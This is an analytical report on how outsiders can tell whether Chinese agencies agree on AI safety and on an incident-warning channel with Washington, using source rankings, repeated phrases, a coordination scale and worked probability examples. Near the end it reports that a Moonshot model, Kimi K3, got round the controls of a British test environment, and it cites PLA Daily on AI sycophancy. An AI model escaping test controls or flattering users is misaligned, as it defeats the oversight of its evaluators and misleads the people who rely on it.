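Outsiders have to judge whether China's agencies agree from what the agencies publish and, less often, from what they do. Published statements are weaker evidence because officials repeat the leadership's phrases whether or not they believe them. It is more revealing when an agency does something it would have avoided if it disagreed, such as sending an intelligence officer to the talks. By December 2026, the agencies used much of the same wording about AI, and several civilian ministries had issued rules together, but very little public information was available about the armed forces (PLA) or the intelligence service (MSS).

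### Which Chinese sources carry weight

Analysts mostly judge a Chinese source by the rank of whoever issued it. The China Project's *Who speaks for the Chinese government?* (2017) presents a ranking by Alice Miller, a former CIA analyst, and the China scholar Michael Swaine that separates authoritative sources, such as leaders' speeches and *People's Daily* editorials, from scholars and tabloids whose views are only their own. Wang's *Political Discourse, Debate, and Decisionmaking in the Chinese Communist Party* (2025) gives most authority to documents that the leaders approve collectively, because the leaders have already argued over the wording. The report to a Party congress, for example, takes about a year to prepare and attracts several thousand suggested changes.

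With government rules added, the order is roughly as follows.

| Source | What it can show | Example on AI |
|---|---|---|
| Central Committee decisions, congress reports, five-year plans | A position the leaders have settled | The 2024 call for a system to supervise AI safety |
| Xi's speeches | The direction officials must follow | His July 2026 speech on human control |
| Plans and rules from the State Council and ministries | What the agencies that signed have agreed to do | The 2023 rules on generative AI |
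| *People's Daily* editorials, then its "commentator" articles | A view the Central Committee has approved | None yet on models escaping control, as far as is known |
| Articles that senior officials sign | What that official wants known | The state security minister's September 2026 essay |
| Scholars and commercial newspapers | What people may say in public | Xiao's proposals for the talks |

This ranking reflects political authority, not legal force. A company has to obey a rule from the internet regulator (CAC), even though the rule ranks below a speech by Xi.

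Whose view an article represents also depends on its type. aisafetychina reported that just before the May summit, the *People's Daily* called AI safety risks a challenge that China and the United States share. That would be the Central Committee's view in an editorial, but the writer's own in a signed column. It is harder to tell whose view an article represents when it is signed with a pen name. The *Qiushi* essay on models escaping control is signed Qing Yuan, which is not in Wang's chart of the names that official writing teams use, but the chart comes from a 2013 study and may lack newer names.

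Low-ranking sources are still useful. The political scientist Jessica Chen Weiss told The China Project that they show the limits of acceptable debate, and that if an article later disappears, its author went too far.

### What repeated phrases show

Party leaders announce many decisions through set phrases, called *tifa*. Wang explains that officials argue about a phrase in internal documents, the leadership publishes it, and lower-ranking officials repeat it word for word to show loyalty. If the industry ministry (MIIT) and the PLA both say that AI must "always remain under human control", the shared wording shows that both are following Xi, which they could do without agreeing on the risk.

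An outsider can learn more from a missing phrase. In 1978 Deng Xiaoping's leadership declared "peace and development" the theme of the times, but some leaders disagreed, and the phrase did not appear in a Party congress report until 1987. If the report of the next congress, due in 2027, leaves out Xi's phrase about human control of AI, someone may have objected to it, or the drafters may have cut it to save space.

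Leaders can also adopt phrases from their subordinates. Wang thinks Xi's goal of a "world-class military", announced in 2016, very likely came from air force researchers who wrote about a "world-class air force" a few years earlier. So when Xi's words on AI match the CAC's safety framework, an outsider cannot tell from the match alone who persuaded whom.

Counting words is a poor way to judge policy priorities. Many foreign analysts concluded that security had become more important than other policies because the word appeared 91 times in the 2022 congress report, up from 54 five years earlier. Wang thinks this was a mistake. In 2012 *Study Times*, a Party newspaper, warned that such counts could mislead officials about what mattered.

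### One word for safety and security

The word those analysts counted, *anquan*, means both "safety" and "security", and Georgetown's CSET has translated it both ways. In CSET's translation of *Basic security requirements for generative artificial intelligence service*, the translator mostly chose "safety", even though the Chinese drafters used "security" in their own English title. The translator of the *Artificial Intelligence Security Standardization White Paper (2019 Edition)* for CSET preferred "security".

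If every ministry signed a sentence promising to strengthen AI *anquan*, they could still mean different things by it. An MIIT official might be thinking of factory software that doesn't fail, a CAC official of a chatbot that won't discuss forbidden politics, and an MSS official of networks that foreigners can't break into. An American who reads "AI safety" in the translation might think all three had promised to stop models escaping human control.

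What the MSS means by "security" is fairly well documented. Hellström, in *Security*, explains that state security in Party usage means consolidating the Party's rule and protecting it from threats at home and abroad. Chen Yixin, the state security minister, used the word in that sense in a September 2026 essay, warning that hostile use of AI could endanger political, institutional and ideological security (Business Standard, *China intelligence chief warns AI could threaten political stability*, 2026). He also wrote that American models such as Anthropic's Mythos could threaten China's critical infrastructure (The Straits Times, *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control*, 2026). Washington would recognise the danger to infrastructure as a frontier AI risk, but it would not want to help China protect its ideological security.

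"Loss of control" is little better. Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2026) found no established definition of the term in Chinese writing on AI, where it usually just means the absence of control. A negotiator could avoid both problems by asking each agency for an example of an incident it would report. Agencies that agree only on a word would probably give quite different examples.

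### Metcalfe's scale

In 1994, the political scientist Les Metcalfe designed a nine-level scale to grade how well ministries coordinate. Peters (2018), in *The challenge of policy coordination*, notes that Metcalfe had the European Union in mind, but thinks the scale suits almost any government. The examples in the table apply the scale to warning Washington about a Chinese AI agent that has escaped.

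| Level | What ministries do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Decide independently | The CAC deals with the agent and tells nobody |
| 2 | Exchange information | It tells the police and the MSS what happened |
| 3 | Consult each other | It asks for their comments on a draft warning |
| 4 | Avoid contradicting each other | All the agencies give foreigners the same account |
| 5 | Search for agreement | They negotiate which incidents China will report |
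| 6 | Accept arbitration | Cai Qi settles a dispute between the CAC and the MSS |
| 7 | Work within limits set above them | No agency may delay a warning by more than a day |
| 8 | Follow central priorities | Stopping escaped agents comes before keeping software flaws secret |
| 9 | Serve one government strategy | Every agency's plans and budget follow one policy on frontier AI |

China's civilian agencies probably reach level 5 when they write AI rules, because each agency that signs has to accept the text, and their superiors can take them to level 6. The public evidence supports level 4 at most between the civilian agencies and the PLA or the MSS. The AI Plus plan, which has central targets and a named coordinator, looks more like level 8. China can therefore coordinate well on AI when its leaders have set a specific goal.

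Peters expects very few groups of organisations anywhere to reach the top levels, so it would be normal for China not to reach level 9. The scale also fits China imperfectly, because Metcalfe meant each level to depend on the ones below it, but Xi can settle a dispute at level 6 between agencies that have never properly consulted each other. The agencies might then obey him without knowing enough about each other's work to carry out his decision.

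### Tests for the four kinds of agreement

The easiest test is whether the *PLA Daily* and the MSS use the same phrases about AI as Xi and the CAC. Statements by individual officers are weak evidence, since officers have more freedom in what they say than the newspaper's editorial writers do.

To show that they share an assessment, the agencies would have to name the same danger in a joint document, and preferably say how serious it must be before they act. A joint rule with such a threshold would be good evidence, because an agency that thought the danger imaginary would have had to oppose the rule or sign it anyway.

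A common mandate is harder to see because governments keep negotiating instructions secret. The most visible clue would be a PLA or MSS official on the delegation. Another would be a ministry with written responsibility for the talks and a list of regulators that must attend, like the one China has already accepted for agriculture.

Outsiders would have more evidence once the agencies began carrying out an agreement. China could name the office that answers the incident channel, or an agency could fund regular tests for dangerous AI capabilities. The best evidence would come after a real incident, when outsiders could see whether China warned Washington, how quickly it did so, and whether the warning was useful.

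### How much should a signal change an outsider's mind?

A signal is strong evidence if agencies that agree produce it much more often than agencies that don't. The numbers in this example are invented to show the arithmetic.

If an outsider initially sees a 20% chance that China's agencies share a mandate, then out of 1,000 governments in the same position, 200 would have a shared mandate and 800 wouldn't. The first signal is that several agencies repeat Xi's phrase about human control. If this happens 80% of the time with a mandate and 40% of the time without one, it would occur in 160 of the 200 governments and 320 of the 800. Of those 480, 160 have a mandate, so the outsider's estimate rises to 33%.

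The second signal is an MSS official on the published delegation list. If this occurs 50% of the time with a mandate and 5% of the time without one, independently of the first signal, then 80 of the remaining 480 governments would have a mandate and list one, and 16 would list one without a mandate. The probability of a mandate would rise to 80 out of 96, or 83%.

A delegate is much stronger evidence of agreement than a slogan, which any ministry can repeat without risk. Sending an intelligence officer exposes that person to the Americans, and a ministry that rejected the negotiating position would have little reason to accept the exposure. The political scientist James Fearon distinguished two ways a government can make a signal credible. It can spend something it won't get back, such as money for a testing laboratory, or make a commitment that would be embarrassing to break.

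The independence assumption keeps an outsider from counting the same evidence several times. Five newspapers that repeat Xi's phrase are all copying the same speech, so together they are worth little more than one signal. Treating them as five independent signals of the first kind would wrongly raise the outsider's belief from 20% to 89%.

The absence of a signal is also evidence. If the outsider saw the full delegation list and found no MSS official on it, the belief would fall from 33% to 21%. If China named MSS officials only one time in five when they attended, finding no name would lower the belief only to 31%, because an official might have attended unnamed.

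### Is Beijing sincere about AI safety?

Sceptics think Chinese talk about AI safety is mainly cover for other aims. According to a contributor to ChinaFile's *Are There Any Good Ideas for AI Governance?*, they argue that Beijing has misled Washington before, on military communication and arms control, and will use the talks to complain about export controls. The contributor accepts that they may be right, but thinks Beijing has become more attentive to AI's risks.

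China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) makes a different objection, that Beijing is sincere about AI safety but means something else by it. It argues that Sheehan, Singer and Anthropic's Jack Clark see more common ground than exists. Ten of the seventeen companies that signed the Chinese safety commitments also contributed to a CAC standard released in March 2025. The standard requires at least 2,000 test questions, refreshed every month, and still lists political offences first. When China Media Project asked DeepSeek's R1 model to recommend Uyghur cultural exchange programmes, the model praised the government's work and recommended none, which would probably count as a safe answer under the standard, judging by its sample questions.

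The argument that China is sincere rests on its domestic regulation. Another ChinaFile contributor counts dozens of Chinese regulatory documents on generative AI, while Washington has relied mostly on existing law. The CAC's registration and testing also delay products that the planners want to spread, which the government would have little reason to accept if it wanted only a talking point.

A measure counts as evidence of concern about frontier AI only if Beijing would not have taken it for another reason. Beijing would have tested chatbots for forbidden politics even if it saw no risk of losing control of AI, so the registration system is weak evidence. The guidelines on AI agents that the CAC and other agencies issued jointly in May 2026 are better evidence, because censorship gives Beijing less reason to issue them. The Straits Times reports that they tell developers to improve their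 ability to detect, block and recover from improper behaviour by agents, and that they list "operational loss of control" as a risk.

China Media Project's article is from July 2025, before the CAC-guided frameworks covered loss of control in much more detail, but its argument about priorities still looks right. Beijing's reported refusal to slow AI development (Rao 2026, *Beijing issues AI warnings but rejects US calls to slow development*) makes an agreement to limit training less likely. It matters much less for an incident channel, which would not slow development.

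If the talks are a cover for other aims, Chinese delegates will probably keep returning to chips and share only what journalists have already reported about incidents. If China's concern about AI risk is real, its regulators will probably start to fail models for dangerous abilities as well as for political answers, even when US officials aren't watching.

### The public record in December 2026

| Kind of agreement | Test | Result | Evidence |
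|---|---|---|---|
| Wording | Military outlets use the leadership's language on AI | Met | The defence ministry and *PLA Daily* both insist on human control |
| Wording | The MSS does too | Met | Chen's essay is built around Xi's statements on AI |
| Assessment | Agencies name loss of control in a joint document | Met, with no known PLA or MSS role | The May 2026 guidelines on agents |
| Assessment | They share a definition and a threshold | Unmet | No established definition in January; no published threshold for warning Washington |
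| Mandate | PLA or MSS officials join the delegation | Unobservable | No full list for 2026; none named at Geneva in 2024 |
| Mandate | A named ministry runs the talks | Unmet | He Lifeng leads, but no text assigns a ministry |
| Carrying out | China names a contact point for incidents | Unmet in public | Neither government has said who will answer |
| Carrying out | An agency commits money to testing for frontier dangers | Unobservable | Laboratories run such tests, but outsiders can't easily see who has promised to keep paying |
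| Carrying out | China warns Washington after a real incident | Unobservable | No publicly known use of the channel |

The results for wording are weaker evidence of agreement than they appear. Jiang Bin, a defence ministry spokesperson, said in March that weapon systems must stay under human control to avoid "technological runaway", according to Xinhua's *Human primacy must be upheld in military AI applications* (2026). Jiang was answering a question about the Pentagon's demand for unrestricted use of American companies' AI, so the remark was also a criticism of Washington. *PLA Daily* has said for years that final authority belongs to the human commander. Lim (2026), in *China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That*, doubts that the PLA can keep this promise.

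The PLA also seems to have its own concern. Liu Zhen reported in the *South China Morning Post* that *PLA Daily* had called AI "sycophancy", the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear, a severe threat. A commander who wrongly believes that an enemy is retreating might get a confident analysis agreeing with him. He would then make a terrible decision while still in control, as Xi's phrase requires. The CAC's guidelines on agents and Chen's warning about American models concern different dangers, so these three parts of the state can all use Xi's language while disagreeing about the risks.

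Chen's essay also shows why the ranking of sources matters. In David Cowhig's translation, *PRC State Security on AI and National Security* (2026), Chen calls innovation the "primary driving force" and security the "baseline requirement", and presents both as Xi's policy. An MIIT official could say the same. The statement doesn't commit the MSS to anything in talks with Washington, and a signed article ranks below a joint rule that the MSS would have to follow.

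Using the invented numbers above, an outsider who had seen the shared phrases but no delegation list would put the chance of a common mandate at about 31% to 33%. The true figure could be well above or below that, since different starting beliefs would give different answers. The results are more useful for showing what to look for next. China could name a contact point without revealing secrets, so a long delay would suggest that the agencies are still arguing over who should do the job or that nobody senior has asked them to settle it. But Washington has not named one either, and Beijing may be waiting for it to go first.

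A real incident would give the clearest evidence. In August 2026, before the two governments agreed on the channel, Kimi K3, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, got round the controls of a test environment at the British AI Security Institute, The Straits Times reports. British testers discovered this themselves. If a Chinese laboratory discovered the same behaviour first, outsiders could learn a great deal from whether Washington heard about it from Beijing or from the news.
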